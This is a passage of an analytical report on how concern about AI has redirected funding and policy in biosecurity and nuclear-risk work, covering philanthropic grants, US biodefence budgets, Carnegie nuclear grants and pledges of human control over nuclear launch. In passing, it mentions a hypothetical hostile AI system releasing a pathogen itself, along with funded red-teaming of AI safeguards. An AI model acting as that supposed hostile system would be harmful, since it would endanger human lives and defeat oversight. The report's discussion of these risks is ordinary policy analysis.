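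The DNA companies, which would bear the cost of mandatory screening, also support it. The heads of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed the letter. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, so a mandate would cost them little while raising costs for competitors that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can entrench established firms. They suggest public NIST standards and independent screening services that small suppliers could use instead of building their own. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would themselves prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulation to its own advantage. It draws on interviews with synthesis companies and scientists who had already spoken out for legislation, so it may underrepresent small suppliers with doubts.

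## How AI money reaches biosecurity work

Suppliers and customers mostly pay for screening, but other biosecurity work needs a funder every year. Private donors have begun to pay for much more of this work, and most of the newer donors give AI as their reason. Public budgets are still many times larger, and in the United States concern about AI has had little visible effect on them.

### The largest private donor

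Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has funded biosecurity since about 2015. A March 2026 copy of its biosecurity page on the reference site Longterm Wiki lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. In its *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 11 May 2026, the biosecurity team expected to direct over $100 million in 2026. That is roughly four times its yearly average so far, though its spending has varied from year to year and website totals tend to lag behind the grants.

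When Coefficient Giving launched the call in April, it warned that AI "could lower barriers for bad actors pursuing novel biological weapons". It was also worried about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules and that immune systems might fail to recognise.

After this opening, AI matters to only some of the work the team wants to fund. The description of the first category, protective equipment and clean air, doesn't mention AI. Its examples are air filters made from household textiles, a cheap device that counts particles inside a respirator, trials of nasal sprays, and room disinfectants that are easy to stockpile. The AI framing makes these measures seem urgent, but they don't depend on AI. A respirator, for example, works the same way whether a virus evolved in a bat or somebody designed it with software.

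The second category, technical safeguards and governance, covers work that qualifies because it concerns AI. Coefficient Giving wants to fund tests of whether models can help experts with novel pathogens, teams that try to break AI companies' safeguards, and measurements of how fast openly downloadable models are catching up. The team would also pay people to use AI to find and fix weaknesses in DNA synthesis screening, so an existing screening programme can qualify by adopting AI.

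Some long-standing biosecurity work did less well. Coefficient Giving placed several activities outside its core priorities and said it was much less likely to fund them:

- metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for pathogens on a list
- far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light for disinfecting the air in occupied rooms
- rapid diagnostics
- countermeasures that would work against many pathogens

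Open Philanthropy had paid for this sort of work before. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* grant list includes an early-warning project at the non-profit SecureBio and antiviral research at the drug company Exscientia. The team didn't explain the ranking, and AI may not have influenced it. The team was still willing to fund advocacy for government spending on detection, which suggests that it considers national sequencing networks too expensive for a foundation.

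### Money from AI companies and their foundations

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. In March 2026 the foundation announced a biosecurity programme to cover "both naturally occurring and AI enabled outbreaks", as part of a larger effort it calls AI resilience.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba notes that societies made fire and electricity safe by building hydrants, circuit breakers and safety codes around them, and he thinks AI needs something similar. He writes that bad actors could use AI to help create many different pathogens and nobody can predict which, so the foundation gives priority to defences that work on any of them, including early detection, protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures.

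Under this argument, nearly all of the older biosecurity agenda counts as defence against AI-enabled attack. The argument is sound, but most of it would hold without AI, because nobody can predict the next natural pandemic either.

The foundation's headline sums cover more than biosecurity. Zaremba wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but these also cover cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, and he gave no figure for biology. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion "in the years ahead" for AI resilience and medical research combined, and the value of that pledge will depend on the value of OpenAI.

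In *Building a three day early warning*, the non-profit SecureBio announced $17.2 million from the foundation for sequencing wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio intends to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three and to extend its swab programme to three more cities. It says AI makes this urgent, noting that frontier models now outscore every human expert it has tested in the expert's own field. Most of the time saved, however, will come from better sample transport, automated laboratory preparation and a reorganised data pipeline. SecureBio also assesses OpenAI's models for biological risk, and it states that the grant places no constraints on what it can publish.

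A funder can make the case for detection work without invoking AI. Blueprint Biosecurity, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit that Coefficient Giving supports, has run its own call for detection projects. Its *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection* opens with the value of early warning for outbreaks "whether naturally occurring, accidental, or deliberate in origin".

The AI Safety Fund is much stricter about which projects qualify. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropists in late 2023, through the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity required every project to focus on frontier AI models, their applications or related tools such as biological design software, so a project to build a better respirator would not have qualified. It offered $350,000 to $600,000 for work lasting up to a year. Suitable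 topics included whether a model could help someone hide a weapons project from a contract laboratory, and whether developers could remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

The grants that followed were small. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who share just over $5 million. Judging by their titles, two to four of the projects concern biology, and the rest deal with cybersecurity or the behaviour of AI agents.

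| Activity | Coefficient Giving, 2026 call | OpenAI Foundation | AI Safety Fund, 2024 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models' biological abilities | Core priority | Funds independent model testing under a separate heading | Core priority |
| Protective equipment | Core priority | Named as a defence | Does not qualify |
| Air disinfection | Filters and vapours are core, ultraviolet is not | Air cleaning named as a defence | Does not qualify |
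| Sequencing for unknown pathogens | Outside core priorities | $17.2 million to SecureBio | Only as part of an AI project |
| Broad countermeasures | Outside core priorities | Named as a defence | Only as part of an AI project |

Some of this money pays for evidence about the threat. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the AI Safety Fund supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The June 2026 open letter on DNA screening was probably referring to this test when it cited AI systems that outperform virologists. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, are also jointly funding a large laboratory study of whether AI helps novices. The Forum did not say how much funding is involved.

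The Hewlett Foundation is funding a University of Virginia project on how well scores on benchmarks like these track what people can do in a laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. If the scores are a poor guide, much of the argument for AI-bio funding will need revising.

AI companies give much of their direct support in kind rather than in cash. In August 2026, OpenAI chose 14 organisations from over 400 applicants for grants. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that they share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each. Each recipient can also get up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, so the credits could be worth 14 times the cash. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is among the recipients, with a project on sharing information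 across borders about AI-related biological risks.

*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar mix on a larger scale. The British government is putting £100 million into the laboratory, while OpenAI and Anthropic contribute up to £200 million in credits and model access. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers developers of biodefence tools sponsored access to its GPT-Rosalind model. Credits are valuable to a group that mainly analyses genomes, but they can't pay salaries or buy respirators, and they presumably cost the companies less than their face value.

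### Start-ups that need a government customer

OpenAI also invests in biosecurity companies. It led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio in November 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). Co-founder Hannu Rajaniemi said Red Queen Bio wants defences to grow at least as fast as the abilities of people who would misuse AI. A month earlier, OpenAI had backed Valthos, a New York biosecurity software company that raised $30 million from several investors. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the aim was to improve overall resilience and that OpenAI would consider more such investments.

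Investors expect a return, so the companies they fund need customers. For Valthos and Red Queen Bio, the obvious buyers are governments, since few private customers will pay to prevent an outbreak that would harm everyone. Aclid, which raised $4 million, is in a better position because it sells screening tools to DNA companies. The November 2026 screening policy should increase demand for these tools.

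### Public budgets are much larger

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, is the main American buyer of countermeasures. Its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays for the late, expensive stages of developing vaccines, drugs and tests. Project BioShield buys the finished products.

Many commentators have reported that the Trump administration proposed cutting BARDA by $361 million, a figure that fits the request for fiscal year 2026. BARDA had $1,015 million in 2025, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. A $361 million cut would leave $654 million, the same amount the administration requested for 2027. Congress did not make the cut and instead raised BARDA's funding to $1,050 million for 2026.

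The reported figure may also overstate what BARDA's programmes stood to lose. The new request would cut BARDA's budget line by $395.6 million, but about $105 million of that is salaries and expenses that ASPR would move to another line. The administration had already proposed a similar consolidation for 2026. If that proposal included the same salaries, the cut to programmes that year would have been about $255 million.

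ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) adjusts for these transfers, in millions of dollars:

| Budget line | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 944 | 654 | −290 |
| Project BioShield | 850 | 725 | −125 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 938 | 938 | 0 |
| Health care readiness, mainly hospitals | 307 | 30 | −277 |
| "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" | 2 | 327 | +325 |
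| All of ASPR, including lines not shown | 3,693 | 3,337 | −356 |

The one large increase, despite its misleading title, would pay for a reserve of pharmaceutical ingredients. The administration wants the reserve to reduce the country's dependence on foreign suppliers. ASPR doesn't mention AI when it explains the increases and cuts. Concern about supply chains evidently attracted more money in this budget than concern about engineered pathogens.

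The private money looks modest beside these sums. Coefficient Giving's expected spending for 2026 is about a ninth of BARDA's adjusted budget. The SecureBio grant, which is large for a non-profit of that kind, equals 6 per cent of the cut BARDA faces for 2027. A generous total, counting all of Coefficient Giving's expected spending, the AI Safety Fund's latest round, the SecureBio and Hewlett grants, the three start-ups' funding and the British government's £100 million, comes to around $300 million, or about a third of BARDA's annual budget. In August 2025 the health department began winding down nearly $500 million of BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects in a single decision.

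The official estimate of need is larger still. ASPR (2026) puts the cost of the countermeasures the United States needs at $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, of which $33.5 billion is unfunded. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that BARDA's part comes to $33.2 billion over three years, compared with $5.3 billion if funding stays at the 2026 level. (The lower figure seems to include Project BioShield.) Agencies asking for money have every reason to aim high, but the largest single item in ASPR's estimate is pandemic influenza, followed by drugs for resistant infections, and neither problem was created by AI.

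Dollar totals are a poor measure of what the money achieves, because a foundation can pay for a cheap prototype that BARDA would never consider. But AI-related philanthropy is unlikely to replace public biodefence. Britain's new laboratory shows that AI framing can attract public money, but it has not yet done so on that scale in the American countermeasures budget.

### Is the money additional?

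A grant adds to biosecurity funding if the funder would otherwise have spent the money on something else. The case for this is strongest for the OpenAI Foundation, which came to biosecurity because of AI and would otherwise more likely have spent the money on cybersecurity, model safety or medical research. SecureBio also had work it lacked the money to do. Its laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but ran well below that because the sequencing supplies cost too much.

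Coefficient Giving helped to build SecureBio's sequencing programme but in spring 2026 listed such work as outside its core priorities. If it did so because it expected the OpenAI Foundation to step in, some of the $17.2 million replaced Coefficient Giving's money. Biosecurity would probably still have gained, since Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team could spend what it saved on respirators and air filters. Neither funder has published anything that shows whether this replacement happened.

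Coefficient Giving's own increase is harder to judge. Its spending of over $100 million in a year means biosecurity as a whole is gaining from this donor, perhaps at the expense of the donor's other causes. But within that total, AI-bio projects may have taken money that would have gone to far-UVC or diagnostics. Checking this would require the team's yearly spending by activity and the proposals it turned down. A list of grants isn't enough, because general support for an organisation such as Blueprint Biosecurity can cover several kinds of work. A total for the whole field would also count some money twice if it included both Coefficient Giving's grants to Blueprint and the grants Blueprint makes with that money.

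The AI Safety Fund's money is mostly new, at least the part from AI companies, but it pays for knowledge about AI models, not direct protection against disease. It may also use up experts' time, which is scarcer than money. A virologist who spends months writing test questions for chatbots isn't doing other biosecurity work in that time, and nobody seems to have measured how much work has been redirected this way.

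Private AI money could in principle make it easier for governments to cut their own spending. That can't explain the cuts proposed for 2026, because the administration announced them in spring 2025, before the OpenAI Foundation had a biosecurity programme. There is also no sign that concern about AI persuaded Congress to reject them.

### Should people move too?

In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, argued that many people in AI safety should consider moving to biosecurity. She had in mind generalists, who are good at running projects, writing or synthesising research, more than technical specialists. She thought AI was much the bigger danger, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, at about 20 to 30 per cent from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology. But she argued that far fewer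 people worked on biosecurity and that much of the remaining work was straightforward, such as stockpiling protective equipment and building detection systems.

The midpoint of Cotra's range for AI risk is about 12 times the midpoint for biological risk. To do equal good in biosecurity, an extra person must therefore remove about 12 times as large a share of the risk as they would in AI safety. Chris Bakerlee of Coefficient Giving has estimated that around 160 people work full-time on catastrophic biological risk. Suppose that each newcomer's contribution shrinks in proportion to the number of people already in the field. Moving from AI safety to biosecurity would then do more good only if AI safety had more than about 2,000 people, or if biosecurity tasks were easier to make progress on. Cotra believed they were easier, and her argument depends heavily on that belief.

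One critic asked whether the biological estimate already included AI. Cotra guessed that it covered people who use AI to make weapons but left out a hostile AI system that releases a pathogen itself. Defences against disease would help in both cases, so the split between AI and biological risk somewhat understates the value of biosecurity. Another critic saw little evidence that biology threatens human survival at all and had struggled to get anyone to describe a plausible route to extinction. The reply gave a concrete example, mirror bacteria. Cotra had also largely taken her estimate from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme and was looking for recruits.

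Another objection was that probabilities of catastrophe leave out much of what is at stake in AI, including who ends up with power and how good the future is if humanity survives. Cotra accepted this as a reason for some people to stay in AI safety, but said that most generalists there were working on hostile AI or ordinary misuse, where she thought the comparison with biology was fair.

Abbey, of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds training programmes, took a similar view. She wrote that for the next person or dollar, biosecurity is probably neglected relative to AI safety, and that the field should grow because AI helps would-be attackers. Her team wants more training in protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilisation, early warning, and rapid countermeasures. Fellowships already offered a handful of places in AIxBio, including a stream at the research programme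 ERA, but Abbey found little teaching on those four defences and hardly any programmes solely on biosecurity. She suggested that existing fellowships add a biosecurity track, as the mentoring programme SPAR had done, and that new ones start in cities such as Berlin, Brussels, Boston and Washington.

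## What the AI frame has brought to nuclear risk work

Nuclear risk work has drawn much less AI-related money than biosecurity. None of the grants described in this section came from an AI company, probably because a chatbot could plausibly help someone make a dangerous virus, while only nine governments have nuclear weapons. Politicians and diplomats have been more responsive, and since 2023 many have endorsed the idea that a human, not a computer, should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

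### The donor that left

The MacArthur Foundation, a Chicago philanthropy that had funded work on international security since 1984, announced in early 2021 that it would leave the nuclear field. Its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* describes the nuclear programme as one of the foundation's time-limited "Big Bets" and explains that the programme was ended because a review had concluded it would not meet its ambitious goals in time. The foundation committed a final $30 million for 2021 to 2023.

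Estimates of how much private funding the field lost with MacArthur's grants range from a third to a half. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used data from a funders' association to calculate that MacArthur gave about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, or 32 per cent of the roughly $47 million a year from all private donors. MacArthur put its own share at around 45 per cent, and some people in the field said the funding had halved.

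These percentages are probably shares of different totals. Toma counted private money for nuclear issues of every kind, while MacArthur counted money for civil society groups, mostly American ones. If MacArthur gave $15 million in both calculations, its percentage implies a total of about $33 million. The field would then have lost around a third of all private nuclear funding, and American think tanks and campaign groups close to half of theirs.

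Toma expected Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, to give about $10 million a year and reduce the gap to $5 million. A later informal estimate put the whole field's funding at $30 million to $40 million a year. That suggests new donors had not made up the loss, though these figures are all rough. Grantees from several fields that the MacArthur Foundation was leaving agreed that the nuclear field had the hardest time, because it was so small to begin with, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*.

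The Hewlett Foundation had phased out its nuclear weapons work by 2015 while building up a cybersecurity programme. That left Carnegie Corporation of New York as the largest private funder. It had spent a little over $160 million on nuclear security in four decades, or about $4 million a year. Longview, the giving network Founders Pledge and several smaller donors provided much of the remaining private funding.

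### What the new grants pay for

In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a joint fund with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peace foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The partners pledged up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie. Carnegie's announcement, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025), is unusually open about whom the fund's founders hoped to recruit. Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, wanted traditional peace funders, donors who worry about existential threats, and "funders seeking to reduce risks associated with emerging and disruptive technologies". The announcement named two such technologies, AI and space.

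The appeal to technology donors doesn't seem to have changed the membership much. The named founding members already funded nuclear work, and the only later member Carnegie has announced, the Global Challenges Foundation, is concerned with global catastrophes in general.

Carnegie had also opened its own call in January 2025, for projects on how AI, space, cyber and quantum technology affect nuclear danger. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) lists the seven winners. Only one project's stated purpose mentions AI. The Arms Control Association, a Washington non-profit, and two partners received $500,000 to write practical safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. Four others study unspecified "emerging and disruptive technologies", which could well include AI. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, is examining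 threats to mobile missile launchers and submarines, which software might make easier to find. The last two projects are about space.

A larger round followed in January 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists 20 recipients. Eight of them, sharing about $3 million, won the consortium's first call, so that money is already counted in the $10.2 million. Both rounds are sorted by stated purpose below.

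| Stated purpose | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions AI | 3 | $1.35 million | 12% |
| New technologies, unspecified | 4 | $2.00 million | 17% |
| Nuclear risks in space | 4 | $1.46 million | 13% |
| Anything else | 16 | $6.63 million | 58% |

One of the three AI grants funds the use of AI as a tool rather than work on its dangers. The recipient, a peacebuilding organisation called Search for Common Ground, is using AI agents to simulate how a crisis escalates and to test ways of calming it. The other two grants, which account for $900,000 of the $11.4 million, went to projects explicitly about AI's effect on nuclear risk.

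The "anything else" row is mostly work that nuclear specialists would have recognised in 1990, including talks between American and Russian experts, a fellowship for young professionals, estimates of China's fissile material, and crisis channels between rival capitals. Carnegie nonetheless mentioned research on AI and space in the opening paragraph of its announcement of the January round. A donor who gave because of AI might feel a little misled, but the older agenda benefited from the arrangement.

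The grant that fits the AI frame best is Carnegie Corporation of New York's $400,000 for the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator, a training programme run by the Institute for Security and Technology in California. The foundation argues in its grant record, *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, that most nuclear experts outside government lack the technical knowledge to judge how AI will affect deterrence and arms control. The programme takes 25 to 30 mid-career specialists a year for two years, so the grant comes to roughly $7,000 to $8,000 per participant.

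The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) describes a programme that combines a week of technical training near San Francisco with monthly online seminars and small group projects on subjects such as early warning and verification. The first group met in July 2026. This is redirection, since participants learn something new, but they keep their jobs and the programme takes up little of their time. Sahil Shah, who leads it, complained that people often discuss AI and nuclear weapons without understanding enough about how the technology works. The training could therefore make specialists more sceptical of loose claims about AI.

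Money has also come from groups concerned about AI. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million to study AI and global risk. That is more than the three Carnegie grants that mention AI combined, but the project also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons, so only part of the money is for nuclear work. It is the clearest case here of concern about AI bringing the nuclear field money it would probably not otherwise have received. Outrider, a foundation that supports journalism on nuclear weapons and climate, runs an AI + Nuclear Reporting Fund for journalists and other creators. In January 2026 Carnegie also gave Outrider $300,000 for workshops to improve reporting on nuclear issues, in a grant that does not mention AI.

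Carnegie was already presenting nuclear risk as a technology problem in 2015, when it gave $3 million to six teams studying how new technology might upset nuclear stability. When Carl Robichaud, who ran the programme, listed the technologies for Inside Philanthropy's *Can Nukes Get Any Scarier?*, he named cyber weapons, precise conventional weapons, hypersonic missiles, space weapons and missile defence, but not AI. Robichaud now directs nuclear policy at Longview, which helped to found the 2025 consortium. RAND won funding in both the 2015 and 2025 Carnegie technology rounds.

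After inflation, Carnegie's $3.2 million in 2025 is worth less than its $3 million in 2015. Carnegie added AI to a theme it already funded at about this level, so the 2025 call is weak evidence that AI has increased total funding.

### Human control of launch

The demand for human control of nuclear launch is also slightly older than the surge of interest in AI. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the Pentagon promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Legislators, presidents, diplomats and Nobel laureates have since made similar statements.

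| Measure | Who backed it | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, 2023 | Four US senators | Nothing, because it did not pass |
| Biden–Xi affirmation, November 2024 | The American and Chinese presidents | Nothing in law; it is a political promise |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act, December 2024 | Congress and President Biden | Sets a policy for the US government, with no penalty attached |
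| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Puts the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda; the rest is not binding |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | More than a dozen Nobel laureates | Nothing; it asks governments to agree a treaty |

The 2023 bill would have had the most legal force. The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control. Its sponsor, Senator Ed Markey, campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons in the 1980s and has long wanted to require Congress's approval for a nuclear first strike. ProPublica's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) shows that the Senate sent the bill to the Armed Services Committee on the day he introduced it,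 1 May 2023, and lists no later action.

Congress did pass a softer version, section 1638 of the FY 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's central sentence, under which the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

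This wording is narrower in one respect than the Pentagon's 2022 promise, which also covered actions that inform the decision. An AI system could supply most of what a president knows about an attack without breaching the part of section 1638 on human action. The advocates who worked on the provision seem to have accepted this. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the AI advocacy group Encode reports that it helped to develop the provision and describes AI in early warning as permitted. Encode also calls the provision the first American policy on AI in nuclear command and control, which overlooks the 2022 review. But its involvement shows that the AI frame brought new lobbyists to a nuclear issue.

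Congress may adopt a firmer rule. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, lists a ban on using AI to decide a nuclear launch among the provisions of S. 4784, which appears to be the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that when the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June, it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Legislators can support the launch ban without giving up other uses of AI they want.

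On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections and did not define "control", and Biden left office nine weeks later. The statement was still notable because China had refused to discuss most other nuclear limits with Washington.

A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems in all nuclear-armed states, and urged those states to publish policies confirming it. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those voting against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

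Governments voted against the resolution even though they had endorsed human control. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) gives their reasons. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for command systems. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan, which abstained, wanted the resolution to cover other dangers where AI and nuclear weapons meet.

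The texts also differ in scope. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the resolution covers the whole system of sensors, communications and planning behind that decision. Its drafters repeatedly described human control as an interim step "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that the nuclear powers don't treat as a practical plan. The governments that were willing to promise human control of the final decision may have been reluctant to accept scrutiny of everything leading up to it.

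American policy on AI had also hardened by then. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it feared a "global governance regime" for the technology. Advocates who attach a nuclear proposal to AI can therefore draw opponents who don't object to the nuclear part.

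### Whether the attention reached arms control

The older agenda got some of the money, as the grant table shows. It also got a place in the Rome Declaration, though a less prominent one than it had a year earlier.

In July 2025 about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago, and the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war. According to CBS News, the participants asked the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to New START at once and to respect the treaty's main limits in the meantime. The 2010 treaty capped each country's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550. On AI, the participants asked only for more dialogue.

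By the following summer, AI had become the more prominent topic. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, took part in a meeting at the papal estate of Castel Gandolfo. They adopted a declaration with six numbered parts, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026). The first five parts deal wholly or partly with AI, including the publication of principles for AI models and a coordinated slowdown in developing them, and the sixth deals with nuclear disarmament.

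The sixth part is still substantial. The laureates asked for negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons within an agreed time, lower alert levels, longer decision times and an end to launch-on-warning, the practice of firing missiles before incoming ones land. They did not name a treaty to replace New START, which had already expired. Linking these requests to AI brought them a bigger audience, including people from the AI companies, but made them one item on a long list. David Gross, a physics laureate who spoke at the signing, acknowledged in Independent Catholic News' *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* that the suggestions were simple and not new.

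One of the Rome requests comes close to relabelling. To keep AI from manipulating nuclear forces, the laureates want nuclear states to carry out "fail-safe reviews", which look for weaknesses that could lead to unauthorised or mistaken use. Congress ordered a review of this kind in 2021, when the usual worries were hackers, insiders and faulty equipment. Such reviews are an AI-independent measure, and asking for more of them makes sense whatever the stated reason.

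None of this preserved the limits on arsenals. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor treaty ready. The AI frame can't fairly be blamed for that. Toma had written in 2022 that the war in Ukraine left no prospect of a follow-on treaty. When the consortium was launched in 2025, Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* judged that President Trump was unlikely to negotiate a major treaty without China, which had rejected talks the year before, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Advocates had a recognised problem and decades of ready proposals, but public interest in AI did not overcome the political opposition.

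Congress has meanwhile passed binding law in the other direction. For years it had used the annual defence act to stop the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, Congress has now made this minimum permanent. The Air Force must also keep all 450 of its launch facilities.

The missile floor affects human control because missiles in fixed silos are easy to target, so a president who waits to see whether a warning is real risks losing them. Arms control advocates have argued for decades that this pressure to launch quickly is one of the most dangerous features of the American arsenal. Congress has adopted a general policy that humans must carry out launch decisions, but also a firm requirement to keep the weapons that give humans the least time to decide.

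### A first agreement, or an easy promise

Supporters of the human-control statements have a reasonable case. Mennesson and Harjani regard the UN resolution as a "first stepping stone". They think the General Assembly can't realistically constrain the nuclear powers directly, but can establish an expectation and keep governments talking about what human control means in practice. The votes against the resolution are some evidence that expectations matter, since governments that thought it meaningless would have had little reason to oppose it.

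Advocates of the AI frame have another good argument, which is that Xi endorsed human control of nuclear decisions even though Beijing would not discuss the size of its arsenal with Washington. A promise to keep humans in control doesn't reveal how many warheads a country has or where they are. Each side also benefits if the other keeps the promise, since nobody wants a rival's program to start a war by mistake. Small agreements have sometimes come before larger ones. The 1963 hotline agreement preceded a partial ban on nuclear tests by only a few weeks, but both were responses to the Cuban missile crisis, so the hotline may not have helped to produce the test ban.

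The sceptical view is that governments agreed to this because they had to give up nothing. No nuclear power is known to want a computer to make the decision alone. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. There is also no obvious way to check compliance, since no government will let a rival inspect the software in its command bunkers. The Rome laureates' proposed treaty has a further weakness, because it would ban only "reckless" integration of AI, and every government will describe its own as careful.

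Sceptics can also point out how much could go wrong while a human remains in control. Suppose an AI system sorts satellite and radar data and classifies a signal as a missile attack. Other software summarises the evidence and ranks the possible responses. Officers brief the president, who has a few minutes to decide and orders a launch. This is consistent with every promise in the table about the final decision, because a human made it, even if the AI system was wrong about the attack.

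Mennesson and Harjani give reasons to take this chain of events seriously. Little real data exists for training or testing such systems. An adversary could corrupt that data without anyone noticing, and people under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation because it looks objective. Stanislav Petrov's judgement was valuable in 1983 because he had grounds to doubt his computer and time to act on that doubt. An officer who sees only one well-presented AI summary may have neither the grounds nor the time.

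The United States, China and Russia all look to AI for early warning, decision support and targeting, according to a comparison of American, Chinese and Russian discussions reproduced in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation. The article describes the three countries' consensus on human control as "loosely defined" and puts more weight on accidental escalation as decisions speed up. It also warns against assuming that AI can only make matters worse, since better processing of sensor data could reduce false alarms. A complete ban on AI in warning systems might therefore give up a safety benefit.

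So far the sceptics are closer to the truth, because none of the five measures requires any government to change a warning system, an alert level or a missile. That may be too harsh a test for statements only a few years old. The more useful parts of these texts have attracted less notice, such as the UN's request that nuclear states publish how they keep humans in control and the laureates' request for longer decision times. Extra minutes would help a president facing a false alarm, whether it came from an AI system or, as in 1983, from a satellite misreading sunlight on clouds.

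## What happens when political interest in AI shifts

A proposal that wins support because politicians care about AI can lose that support for reasons unrelated to biology or nuclear weapons. In January 2025, a new American president who wanted fewer rules for AI companies revoked the executive order underlying the federal framework for DNA screening. In spring 2026, the same administration became worried about AI, mainly because new models had become good at hacking, and biosecurity benefited incidentally.

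### The revocation of January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order because it held that the order hindered innovation. DNA screening played no visible part in this dispute, but OSTP had introduced its 2024 screening framework as something that "helps manage the risks of AI". The framework therefore lost the order it was based on and much of its stated purpose.

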